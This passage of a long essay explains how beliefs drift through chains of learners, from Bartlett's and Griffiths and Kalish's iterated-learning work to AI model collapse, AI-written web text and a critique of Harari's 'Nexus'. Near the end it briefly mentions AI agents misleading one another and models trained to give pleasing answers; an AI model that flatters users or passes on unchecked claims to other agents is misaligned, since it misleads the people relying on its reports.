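None of these philosophers asked how a set of beliefs changes as people pass it on. In 1932 the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett published experiments on what he called serial reproduction. One person studied a picture or a story and reproduced it from memory. The next person studied only that reproduction and made another, and so on along the chain. Bartlett concluded that the reproductions came to resemble what his participants already tended to expect.

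His evidence is hard to assess because there is no obvious way to measure how closely a story matches a reader's expectations, and nobody had established those expectations beforehand. A psychologist who sees only the last version of a story can always find some expectation that it fits.

In 2007 three psychologists reported a version of the experiment that avoided this problem. A computer showed each participant a horizontal bar, and the participant adjusted a vertical bar to the height they thought went with it. In the 50 training trials, the computer then showed the correct height. The test that followed gave no feedback and used 25 of the old widths and 25 new ones. Earlier studies had found that people learn this kind of relation most easily when height increases linearly with width, and that they tend to start by guessing that it does, so the experimenters knew what bias to look for.

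The experiment placed 288 students in 32 chains of nine. The first person in each chain learned one of four relations between widths and heights: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve, or a random pairing. Each later person trained on the previous person's test answers without knowing it, and the participants never met. The computer still told them when they were wrong, but it now compared their answers with the previous participant's.

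Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains settled on a rising line. Three ended with a falling line, and one had not settled after nine people. So at least seven of the eight chains that began with random pairs ended with a clear rule, although their starting data contained none. The falling line lasted longer than the other alternatives. All eight chains that started with it kept it for at least one generation, and two still had it at the end.

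The students received plenty of feedback and most probably learned from it conscientiously, but after the first generation none of it came from the original relation, so it could not correct what earlier students had added. Nine generations are too few to show where the chains would settle, and the experimenters said they would need much more data to find out. The students also faced no consequences for getting the relation between two bars wrong.

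### Why a chain of learners loses the evidence

Two of the three psychologists had a theory that predicted this result. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain learns from the output of the one before. They mainly wanted to explain why human languages share features, so their learners infer a language from a sample of somebody's speech. The same mathematics applies to any hypothesis that people infer from each other's output.

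A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability *P*(*h*) to each hypothesis *h* before the learner sees any data. The learner also knows the probability *P*(*d*|*h*) that somebody who holds *h* will produce data *d*. After seeing *d*, the learner calculates a new probability for each hypothesis, called the posterior:

*P*(*h*|*d*) = *P*(*d*|*h*) *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*).

Here *P*(*d*) is the overall probability of the data, the sum of *P*(*d*|*h*) *P*(*h*) over the hypotheses. The learner then adopts one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its posterior. If a hypothesis has a posterior of 0.7, about seven in ten learners who see those data will adopt it. The learner uses the adopted hypothesis to produce new data, and the next learner sees only those data.

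Suppose that somewhere in the chain there is a teacher who holds each hypothesis with exactly its prior probability. That teacher produces data *d* with probability *P*(*d*). To find the probability that the next learner adopts *h*, we add up over all the data the learner might see:

Σ *P*(*h*|*d*) *P*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*d*|*h*) *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*).

The first step uses the formula for the posterior, in which *P*(*d*) cancels. The second step holds because the probabilities of everything that *h* could produce add up to 1. So the next learner and every later one also hold each hypothesis with its prior probability. Mathematicians call such a distribution stationary.

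Each learner's hypothesis depends on earlier learners only through the one immediately before, so the sequence of hypotheses is a Markov chain. If such a chain can move between any two hypotheses and does not go round in a fixed cycle, it approaches its one stationary distribution from any starting point. Here that distribution is the prior, so after enough generations the probability that a learner holds a hypothesis is close to its prior probability, whatever the first learner saw.

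This calculation does not include the truth. Even if the first learner had excellent evidence, it entered the chain only once, while the prior influences every generation. Griffiths and Kalish suggest that the result extends from languages to legends, religious concepts and social norms, which would all gradually come to fit people's biases.

### A contaminated well

Suppose a village well is contaminated, and the villagers give this a prior probability of 0.2. The first villager sees one sign of the well's condition, and such signs are correct nine times in ten. She decides whether the well is contaminated, then makes one remark about it to a second villager. Remarks match the speaker's belief nine times in ten. The second villager decides from that remark alone, then makes a remark to a third, and so on.

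If the evidence points to contamination, the posterior probability of contamination is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69.

If it points to a safe well, the same calculation gives about 0.03. The first villager sees the right sign nine times in ten, so the chance that she believes the truth is 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.63. The second villager has the same chance of 0.63 if she believes the truth. If she believes that the well is safe, his chance falls to 0.1 × 0.69 + 0.9 × 0.03, or about 0.09. Over many such villages, the share of second villagers who believe the truth is therefore 0.63 × 0.63 + 0.09 × 0.37, or about 0.43. Each further step reduces the distance from 0.2 by the same factor, so in generation *n* the share is roughly

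0.2 + 0.8 × 0.53ⁿ.

By the fifth generation it is 0.23, and it approaches 0.20 as the chain gets longer. A villager who looked at the well five times and considered all five signs together would be right about 97% of the time.

Now suppose that each later villager has a one-in-five chance of seeing a sign at the well instead of hearing a remark. If *x* is the long-run share who believe the truth, then

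*x* = 0.2 × 0.63 + 0.8 × (0.63*x* + 0.09(1 − *x*)),

which gives *x* ≈ 0.35. That is better than 0.20 but well short of 0.63, the share if everybody went to the well. If half of them went, it would be 0.49. Outside evidence helps less than one might hope because each villager passes on a single remark and the next one starts again from the prior, so the village never builds up a body of evidence.

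The table compares these chains with two others. In every row the first villager's evidence comes from the well.

| What each later villager does | 1st generation | 2nd | 5th | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears one remark | 63% | 43% | 23% | 20% |
| Hears one remark, or one time in five sees a sign at the well | 63% | 47% | 36% | 35% |
| Hears five remarks from the same villager | 97% | 94% | 85% | 20% |
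| Hears one remark and adopts the likelier hypothesis | 90% | 82% | 66% | 50% |

More communication slows the loss but does not prevent it. With five remarks per generation, 30% of villagers still believe the truth in the fiftieth generation, but the share still falls toward 20%. More careful communication has a similar effect. If only one sign or remark in a hundred is misleading, most villagers believe the truth until the sixteenth generation. Someone who watched such a chain for a few generations could easily conclude that it was reliable.

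The villagers apply Bayes' rule correctly, but each wrongly assumes that a remark about contamination is nine times as likely if the well is contaminated as if it is safe. That ratio was right for the sign the first villager saw, but it has fallen to about 1.3 by the time the fifth villager hears a remark, because the information has passed through other villagers. Language learners don't make this mistake. A child wants to know what language her parents speak, and their speech is direct evidence of that. A language is a convention in the sense used earlier, so the theorem predicts that it will change but not that anyone will be wrong about it. The chain produces errors only when people use it to learn about something outside it, like a well.

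### Which assumptions matter

Under the theorem, an isolated chain loses its original evidence, but whether the result is false depends on the prior. If the villagers had given contamination a prior of 0.95, about 96% of first villagers would have believed the truth, and the share would have fallen only to 95%. Griffiths and Kalish stress that a prior need not be innate. It includes anything that makes a hypothesis easier to adopt, such as limited memory or experience from other sources. Learners with much relevant experience may therefore do well in isolation on matters that do not change. They will do worse on anything that has happened since they were isolated, as Gemini 3 did when its training data strongly suggested that the year was 2024.

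The theorem also assumes that learners sample a hypothesis from the posterior. If they always adopt the most probable hypothesis instead, a villager in the one-remark chain believes whatever the remark suggests, because a single remark outweighs a prior of 0.2. Errors in both directions are then equally common, and the limit is 50%. The same is true for any prior that gives the truth a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Outside that range, no single remark can outweigh the prior, so everybody believes the truth from the first generation on if its prior probability is above 0.9, and nobody ever does if it is below 0.1. In the second case, occasional visits to the well would not help, since one sign is no more persuasive than one remark.

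Learners who choose the most likely hypothesis can also turn a slight bias into a strong one. Suppose that half of all remarks fit both hypotheses equally well. A villager who hears one of these relies on the prior and believes that the well is safe. Under Griffiths and Kalish's formula, only 8% of villagers then believe the truth in the long run. The share is the same if the prior for contamination is 0.4, which favours a safe well only slightly. Learners who sampled would have ended at 40%.

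Griffiths and Kalish cite experiments in which people's choices roughly match the probabilities, as sampling predicts, but they add that researchers have not studied this in depth for language. The bar experiment does not show whether people sample, because both kinds of learner would tend to end up with a rising line.

The theorem also assumes that all learners share the same prior and that each has one teacher. Griffiths and Kalish extend the result to a very large population where each newcomer learns from one randomly chosen member, and show that the share who hold each hypothesis approaches the same limit. But the result changes if people hear from several others and misjudge how the remarks are related. Suppose each villager hears one remark from each of two people and treats both as coming from the same person. In a large village of samplers, the share who believe the truth then falls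 to about 8.5%, less than half the prior. This happens because villagers take two agreeing remarks as strong evidence, and in a village that mostly thinks the well is safe, the remarks usually agree that it is. If the prior had favoured the truth, the same mistake would have raised the share who believe it.

Finally, the model assumes that everyone is equally likely to become a teacher, whatever they believe. Griffiths and Kalish acknowledge that the result could easily fail without this assumption. People who drink from a contaminated well may fall ill, and their neighbours may then stop listening to them or start copying the families who stayed healthy. The villagers would then be getting information about the well even if none of them ever tested the water. This depends on the error visibly harming the people who believe it. Judges who wrongly convicted women of witchcraft were not harmed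 by their error, and some of them benefited from it.

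## Models trained on the output of earlier models, 2023–2026

In 2023, two research groups released studies of chains of AI models. They trained a model on real data, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and so on. In both studies, later models were worse than the first. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In the early stage, models lose information about rare cases in the original data. In the late stage, their output bears little resemblance to that data and often has much less variety.

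### How rare facts disappear

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error. The main one is sampling error, which occurs when a finite dataset leaves some things out by chance. It has no preferred direction, but it is enough to cause collapse by itself. A model may also be unable to represent the data, as when somebody fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Finally, a training procedure may favour certain patterns however much data it gets. Such a preference can push every generation the same way, as the shared prior did in the chains that Griffiths and Kalish analysed. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) connects the research on model collapse with the research on such chains.

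Suppose one text in a corpus of 1,000 mentions a fact, and a model learns the frequencies in the corpus perfectly. The model then generates 1,000 new texts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning the fact. The probability that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model, trained only on these texts, gives the fact a probability of zero, so no later model can recover it.

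Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. If *m* texts mention a rare fact at the start, the probability that at least one still does after *k* rounds is very nearly

1 − exp(−*m* *g*ₖ), where *g*₁ = 1 and *g*ₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−*g*ₖ).

Each mention of a fact leads, on average, to one mention in the next round, but some lead to none, so a fact can die out the way a surname can.

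| Texts that mention the fact at the start | Still present after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

The size of the corpus hardly matters as long as each new corpus is as large as the last. A fact with one mention in a billion texts is about as likely to disappear as a fact with one mention in a thousand. The facts that survive become more common. Of 100 facts that start with one mention each, about 16 remain after ten rounds, with six mentions each on average.

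Something similar happens to quantities such as people's heights. Suppose each model fits a bell curve to 100 numbers, then draws 100 new numbers from it for its successor. If each model calculates the variance by dividing by 100, it slightly underestimates the spread, so the expected variance falls by 1% per round. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

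Shumailov and colleagues divide by 99 instead, which removes this bias, so the average variance over many chains stays the same. But a few chains with very large variance keep that average up. The median chain has only about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds, and the variance of any chain tends to zero with probability 1.

The centre of the curve moves as well. With the unbiased estimate, the average squared distance between the centre and its starting point after 100 rounds equals the original variance. The steps get smaller as the variance shrinks, and Suresh and colleagues show that the centre eventually settles. The last models in the chain therefore produce almost identical numbers, which may be some distance from the original average.

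### From church towers to jackrabbits

To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small model that Meta had already trained on other text. They measured its perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting a text. Its perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles was 115 at first and 34 after training on the real articles. The researchers then gave the model blocks of 64 tokens from the articles and had it write the next 64. They trained the next model on what it wrote, and so on for nine generations.

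When the researchers kept none of the original text, later models predicted real articles less well than the first. The decline was minor when they included a random 10% of the original data in each round. However, those models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the real text.

One test passage was about the design of medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a sentence that dated the same church to both the 18th century and the late 19th century. The second model's continuation placed a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. After five generations of training on model output, the continuation was a list of languages, and after nine it was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

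The researchers generated the text with beam search, which may have contributed to the repetition because it searches for highly probable continuations and so tends to repeat common phrases. They tried penalising repetition, but this doubled the perplexity compared with the original experiment.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained successive models on pictures of faces generated by their predecessors. A faint cross-hatched pattern, which may have come from the model's design, became stronger in each generation. In another chain of models, handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth generation.

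Developers often adjust a model so that it produces better-looking but less varied pictures. When Alemohammad and colleagues did this, the digits stayed realistic, but their variety disappeared even faster. They found that adding a fixed set of real images slowed the decline without stopping it, while adding enough new real images in every round kept both quality and variety steady.

### Adding new data to the old

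In these experiments, the researchers mostly discarded each generation's data before training the next model. On the web, older text stays available when a company releases a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing old data with adding to it. The researchers trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The next model trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far.

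When new stories replaced old ones, the models got worse at predicting the original kind of story. When new stories were added to the old ones, models of all sizes did as well as before or improved. Part of this advantage might have come from having more data, so the researchers also tried replacing the old stories with larger and larger collections of new ones. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

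Accumulating data worked about as well for models of molecules. For pictures of faces, it slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. The results for stories show that a chain of models can preserve the data it started with, but they provide little evidence about human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original collection.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. Suppose a quantity, such as the price of a house, is a weighted sum of several features plus random noise. The first model estimates the weights from the real prices of a batch of houses, with an expected squared error of *E*. The second model estimates them from the first model's predicted prices for the same houses, with fresh noise added.

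If each batch replaces the last, every model starts from its predecessor's estimate and adds an independent error, so the expected squared error after *n* models is *nE*.

If the batches accumulate, the *n*th model has *n* of them. The best fit to the first *n* − 1 batches is the previous model's estimate, and the best fit to the new batch is that estimate plus a new error. The best fit to all of them is the average, so the estimate moves by only 1/*n* of the new error. Squared errors therefore grow by *E*/*n*², and the total is

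*E*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which is always less than *E*π²/6, or about 1.64*E*.

| What each model trains on | Error after 10 models | After 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest batch | 10*E* | 100*E* |
| Only synthetic data, but more each time | 2.9*E* | 5.2*E* |
| The real batch and all synthetic batches | 1.55*E* | 1.63*E* |
| A new real batch each time, keeping the old ones | about 0.1*E* | about 0.01*E* |

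The last row is not part of their analysis, but it shows that the chain lacks new real data. Accumulating synthetic data limits how far later models drift from the first, but correcting the first model's mistakes requires more real data. The theorem also assumes that the true weights never change, so if a chain started with last year's house prices, its error would stay small only as a description of last year's prices.

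### How much synthetic data is too much

A bounded error can still be a problem. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Strong Model Collapse* that if as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving a model. They also found that larger models can make this worse, although very large ones may reduce it.

Even a small share of bad data can have this effect. If 1% of the measurements of a table come from a ruler that reads one centimetre too long, taking more measurements reduces the random error in the average but still leaves it 0.1 millimetres too high. An error that small matters when making precision instruments, but rarely otherwise. A proof that more data stops helping therefore does not show how much worse the model gets.

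The type of synthetic data matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of training and found no decline in performance when the synthetic part of the training data was existing documents rephrased by a model. Textbook-style synthetic data produced patterns like those of model collapse. One likely reason is that a rephrased document still contains information from its human author, whereas a model writing a textbook has to supply most of the facts itself.

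Researchers still disagree about how much human data is enough to prevent collapse. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024), a review, concludes that adding fixed or fresh real data helps only temporarily. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that small fixed proportions of human data don't prevent collapse but that a sufficient amount does. The review's conclusion looks too pessimistic, because Alemohammad and colleagues kept image models stable with fresh data. However, the amount that worked for images may not be enough for text.

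### Synthetic data that somebody has checked

Developers can also discard synthetic data that fail a check, for example by running programs a model has written and keeping only those that work. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that such selection can prevent collapse, and summarizes its advice as "verification is all you need". *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) makes a related point about image models. A verifier or fresh real data had prevented decline across generations, but nobody had yet found a method that fully prevented it in a closed loop without outside knowledge.

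Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. About 87% of the accepted answers are then correct. If the next model reproduces that proportion and the verifier filters its answers too, the share rises to about 97%. The share rises because the verifier, though imperfect, adds information in every round.

If the verifier is wrong about this question, and accepts 90% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones, filtering reduces the share of correct answers from 60% to 25% in the first round and 7% in the second. A program that runs code would rarely make this mistake, because the result does not depend on what the model predicts. A second language model trained on much the same text might well make it. The later generations would also look better than the earlier ones to anyone who judged them by consistency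 or by how often the verifier accepted their answers.

### What researchers mean by collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of "model collapse". Three define it as a rise in the model's average error: any rise, a catastrophic rise, or a rise without limit. In four others, the model loses rare cases, loses nearly all variety, merges or drops whole categories, or produces things that the real data could not have contained. The eighth is a change in how much a model improves with more data.

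Some of the disagreements arise because researchers define collapse differently. In one of Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments, a measure of the distance between synthetic and real faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the images had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and concluded that the models had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

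Schaeffer and colleagues raise a similar objection to the experiment with the Wikipedia articles, in which the models did not keep getting worse. Perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Shumailov and colleagues still called this collapse, partly because later models had begun to write text that the first would never have produced.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect future models to lose some rare information but not to fail catastrophically. They argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, above all that developers discard all their old data. Two of the four also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they are not neutral, but the experiments largely support them on this point.

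Their argument about timing offers limited reassurance, because most rare facts would disappear long before total collapse. They calculate how long a chain of models would take to lose all variety if each trained only on its predecessor's output. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. With a quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But in the same mathematical model, a fact mentioned only once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, even in a corpus of that size. Keeping the original text prevents this loss.

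### Whether collapse produces fictions or only blandness

A model that loses a fact becomes ignorant rather than mistaken. The texts about church towers contain false claims, but they are not a self-reinforcing fiction, because none of those claims lasts from one sample to the next. The first model, which had never trained on another model's output, made a fluent false statement about a church. Nine generations later the output was too strange for any reader to believe, so training on model output made the errors easier to spot in this experiment.

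Other models may decline less visibly. *SynthSentry* (2026), a proposal for detecting synthetic text in training data, cites evidence that language models in such chains can remain fluent while becoming less factually accurate. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) found that standard performance measures stayed stable at first, even though the models were already concentrating their probability on fewer possible outputs.

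In *ForTIFAI* (2025), by contrast, ordinary tests did detect the decline. Scores on tests that included grammar, everyday reasoning and school mathematics fell over six stages of training. They still fell, but more slowly, when the training objective was changed so that the models learned less from words they already predicted confidently.

Fluent errors amount to a shared fiction only if the models make the same ones. Whether a chain of models converges on a single false claim depends partly on how they generate text. Suppose that 90% of the texts that answer a question are right, and the other 10% all give the same wrong answer. If each model reproduces the proportions it sees, those proportions will drift at random until all the texts agree. The probability that they agree on the wrong answer equals its original share, 10%. With 1,000 texts per round, reaching agreement on either answer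 takes about 650 rounds on average, so the danger is remote.

It can happen much faster if the models favour their most probable answers. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from its probabilities unchanged, and at 0.5 it first squares them and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose that 60% of the texts give a wrong answer and that temperature works on whole answers as it does on tokens. At 0.5, the wrong answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that their models got worse faster at a lower temperature when new stories replaced old ones, but they did not test for false claims.

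A wrong majority that grows from 60% to 96% comes closer to a self-reinforcing fiction than anything in the published experiments. Training makes a claim more probable each time it occurs in the data, whether the occurrence is an independent report or a copy. The same process removes errors when the right answer starts in the majority, because 60% right also becomes 96% right. The risk is therefore greatest on questions where most existing text is already wrong or has become out of date.

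### How much of the web AI has written

A model that learns from the web will increasingly learn from text written by other models. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used a detector on 10,000 randomly chosen English-language pages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. According to The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026), the share in a related sample was 9.3% on .com addresses but about 1% on .edu and .gov ones.

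The share among new pages is much higher. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* gives Pew's figure as 35% for pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages have such a date, and Pew Research Center warns that they are not a random sample. But a separate study, summarised in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), found the same share among websites that were new by mid-2025. It also found that the growth of AI text was making writing on the web more similar in meaning and more positive in tone.

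Estimates for articles are higher still. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the firm Graphite classed around half of new English-language articles as mainly AI-written, based on a sample of 55,400 pages from Common Crawl, an archive that developers often use for training data. The share had reached 48% two years after ChatGPT's release and then stopped rising. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 report in which Europol, the EU's police agency, expected AI to generate 90% of online content by 2026. All these counts depend on detectors, which can mistake human text for AI text and vice versa.

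The difference between old and new pages matters more than the overall share of model-written text. Developers can keep the large body of human writing about events before 2022. For more recent events, a third or more of the available text may come from models. Many of those models will have worked from human reports, but developers cannot easily tell which ones did.

Most developers disclose little about what they do with this text. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) lists training sources for prominent language models, but only those that developers had stated explicitly. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the leading laboratories have already collected large stores of human text and are improving their filters. They also point out that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion, which is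 evidence against the idea that developers discard old data.

Some developers use synthetic text deliberately. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how to train a language model entirely on synthetic data. This need not cause collapse if the models that write the text were trained on human writing, or if someone checks the results. The risk grows if developers repeat the process for many generations without either safeguard.

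Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies share information about which text came from their models, since nobody knows how to track such text at scale. Quality filters are only a partial substitute, because they can remove repetitive or garbled pages but may miss a false claim on a fluent page.

A person or an organisation has usually decided to publish AI text before it reaches the web. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes this open social loop from the closed technical loop in most experiments on model collapse. Editors and readers may catch errors that a chain of models would pass on, but they also choose text because it is cheap, persuasive or popular, and a false claim can be all three. The social loop can also affect what people read and repeat even if no developer trains another model on the text.

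## Harari's argument about AI networks and the replies to it, 2024–2026

Harari worries more about models already in use than about model collapse. He expects banks, armies and governments to give millions of "AI bureaucrats" authority over people's lives, with less and less human involvement. He made this argument in *Nexus* in September 2024 and has defended it since in interviews and talks.

The part that concerns isolated AI systems runs roughly as follows:

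1. Information always connects the members of a network, but it represents reality only some of the time.
2. True accounts cost more to produce than fictions, so they lose unless somebody tilts the contest in their favour.
3. Computers can now make up stories and take decisions, and pass them to other computers with no person in between.
4. These computers make mistakes.
5. A network of computers has no way to correct its mistakes, or people correct them too slowly.
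6. Such a network will therefore build up false beliefs and act on them.

Even if the first five steps are true, they do not establish the last one. A network can make many mistakes without building up a false belief if the mistakes differ and its members compare them. The network also has to survive acting on its beliefs.

### The pigeon and the zebra

In October 1918, American artillery in northern France shelled more than 500 American soldiers trapped behind German lines. Their commander sent his true position by carrier pigeon. In the popular version, a badly wounded bird named Cher Ami delivered the note and saved them. Harari tells this story in the first chapter of *Nexus* and retracts much of it in the second. He cites the historian Frank Blazich, who used military records in 2021 to show that headquarters had learned the position about twenty minutes before the pigeon arrived. There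 is also no proof that the bird was Cher Ami, who may have been wounded in a different battle.

The story was good publicity for the army's Pigeon Service. Journalists, poets and film-makers added details, and even survivors of the battalion came to accept the popular version, so anyone who asked them would have seemed to get independent confirmation. It took about a century to correct the story, using records that soldiers had written before it existed.

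So information can hold people together without being true. True information can do it too, as in Harari's example of the moon landing, which 600 million people watched on television. His cases show that a network can function without the truth on some matters, but not how often this happens, because he picked them from the whole of human history. James Ball, reviewing the book for The Spectator, was wry about its sweep, noting that the present is, "conveniently", the most exciting moment in 70,000 years.

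Harari also compares information to DNA. Nothing in a zebra's DNA represents a lion, but the DNA leads to the production of adrenaline, which helps the zebra run away. He concludes that we should judge DNA by how fit it makes the animal, not by whether it is truthful. But fitness depends on contact with the world. A zebra that cannot produce adrenaline will eventually meet a lion, and it will be no safer if other zebras share the mutation. An AI network could likewise do without accurate descriptions if something outside it kept removing the parts that worked badly, but an isolated network has nothing outside it to do this.

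### Money and other things that agreement makes true

Harari uses the word "fiction" very broadly. In the IMF's *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (2024), he calls money a fiction with no objective value, since nobody can eat or drink a banknote. In *Nexus* he lists fictions alongside errors and lies, and describes how Nazi and Stalinist delusions about race and class helped make millions of people march together. A convention like money needs only acceptance to work, but Nazi claims about race were false however many people accepted them. The success of money is therefore not evidence that networks do well on false beliefs.

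Harari, in *Why advanced societies fall for mass delusion*, gives an example from ancient Mesopotamia that helps to distinguish a change in a social convention from a factual error. Before writing, a field belonged to somebody because the neighbours agreed that it did, so he could not sell it without their consent. Once a clay tablet recorded the owner, he could sell the field by handing over the tablet, and a distant king could find out whom to tax. This changed how ownership worked, but nobody had made a mistake. If the tablet gave the wrong size for the field, that would be an error even if every scribe agreed with it.

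Harari's term "inter-computer reality" covers things like ownership. He points out that most money is already data moving between computers, and that AI can now devise new kinds of currency. Such a currency might be unfair or too complicated for anyone to understand, which are good reasons to worry about it, but it would still be a convention. The eighth chapter of *Nexus* is titled "Fallible: The Network Is Often Wrong", but a network can be wrong only about things that do not depend on its own agreement.

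In practice a convention can hide an error. Suppose a bank's program predicts that half of a group of 1,000 loan applicants will default, and classes them all as high-risk. The class is a convention, and it has real effects because the bank refuses everyone in it. Other banks' programs count the refusals against the applicants, so those banks refuse them too. The prediction is a factual claim, but no bank finds out whether it was true, because nobody lends to these people. One bank could test it by lending to 50 of them at random, at the risk of a few bad loans. If 46 repaid, the bank would have strong evidence that the prediction was wrong.

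### When the truth is worth paying for

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Nathan Gardels for the magazine Noema, Harari gave three reasons why fiction tends to beat truth. The first is that truth takes more time and money to produce. A historian of Rome may spend ten years learning Latin, Greek and how to read inscriptions, while a novelist can write down the first thing that comes to mind. Truth is also complicated, and it often hurts. He thinks more information does not help, because most of it is junk. He wants societies to pay for institutions that look for the truth, such as universities, newspapers and courts.

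This argument is persuasive about the fall of Rome, but many claims cost much less to check. Suppose one record in 50 is wrong and each undetected error costs a firm £100. A check that catches every error then saves an average of £2 per record, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Counting boxes on a shelf or running a program often does. A firm that makes up its stock figures avoids the cost of counting but has to pay for the resulting errors.

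An institution has less reason to check for errors when other people suffer the consequences. A court that convicted an innocent woman of witchcraft lost nothing, so it had nothing to gain from even an easy check. Similarly, a bank that wrongly refuses a loan loses a little interest, while the applicant may lose a house. Harari's premise is therefore strongest where checking takes a lot of money or effort, or where the people who could check do not suffer from the error.

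Harari's third reason, that people avoid painful truths about themselves and their countries, applies to machines only indirectly. A stock-keeping agent has no national pride, but it may still tend to give pleasing answers if its developers trained it on ratings from people who liked such answers.

### Whether the chain needs an agent in it

According to the page *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari* on Pedro Doria's wiki, the book treats AI as the first technology to form chains of computers that bypass human intermediaries. Computers have exchanged data for decades, so the new element must be what they can do with it. In his talk, Harari counts a coffee machine as AI if it predicts what the customer wants or invents a drink nobody has tasted, but not if it just makes an espresso when somebody presses a button. Like ordinary computers, AI systems in a chain can pass on a wrong number, but they can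 also make up an explanation for it.

Harari also insists that AI is an agent, not a tool. He told Gardels that people decide what to print on a press, but an AI can itself decide which books to print. One objection is that he credits machines with agency they lack. When Harari appeared in 2025 on the podcast Possible, its co-host, the technology investor Reid Hoffman, presented AI as another in a long line of tools. But Hoffman put the chance that AI turns out to be something like a new species over the next century somewhere between zero and 100%.

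The evidence Harari offers Gardels is weaker than his conclusion. Social media companies set their algorithms to increase the time people spent on the platforms, and the algorithms came to promote hatred and fear because these worked best, though nobody had told them to. But people chose the goal and could have changed it when they saw the results. Harari also describes the AI systems of the time as "idiots" outside a narrow field, and compares them to a tax lawyer who would be helpless in the savannah but is powerful inside the American legal system. On that account, most of an AI system's power comes from the position people have given it.

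The objection matters for deciding whom to blame, but it does little to weaken the argument about false beliefs, because the agents in the tea shop did not need goals of their own to mislead each other.

The social media case is a bigger problem for the opposite view, that contact with reality keeps AI systems accurate. The platforms' algorithms had constant contact with reality, because every click measured what real people did, and they learned accurately what kept people watching. But the clicks didn't test whether the posts were true. An outside check corrects only the claims it tests, so a network can be right about its audience and still spread falsehoods about other subjects.

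People with the same formal role in an AI-assisted decision can exercise very different amounts of oversight. Harari described two accounts to Gardels of how Israel had used AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. In one, people approved the system's choices with very little oversight, for lack of time or perhaps willingness. In the other, analysts reviewed all the relevant data before anyone acted. Harari did not know which to believe and thought that practice had probably varied during the war.

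### Mistakes that agree with each other

AI systems and people both make mistakes, but a hundred doctors who decide separately can outvote most of each other's errors. Harari's main worry about fallibility is a dictatorship that puts a single AI at its centre. He calls this Leninist AI, and told Gardels that it would sooner or later make a terrible mistake with nothing to correct it. He contrasts it with a distributed network like the United States, where many people and companies make their own decisions and voters can replace an official who gets things wrong.

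By that standard, a thousand agents running on copies of one model are less distributed than they look. Each may have its own task and memory, but if the model has learned something false, they all start with the same mistake. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so they may share some errors too. Harari's argument needs the extra premise that AI agents share errors, which experiments can test.

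Some critics of language models would reject an earlier step in the argument, because they hold that a system that has learned words only from other words does not know what any of them mean. This difficulty is known as the symbol grounding problem. On this view, a model's statement about tea does not express a false belief, because the statement is not about anything.

One reply is that a word can refer to something through the history of its use. Most people who mention the emperor Augustus know very little about him, but they can still talk about him because the name was passed down to them from Romans who had met him. A language model got the name from the writing of these same people. It is unclear whether this is enough for the model to refer to Augustus, since a photocopier also reproduces the name without referring to anybody. But a model also uses the name in new sentences and answers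 questions about him, so it does not obviously fail to refer to him.

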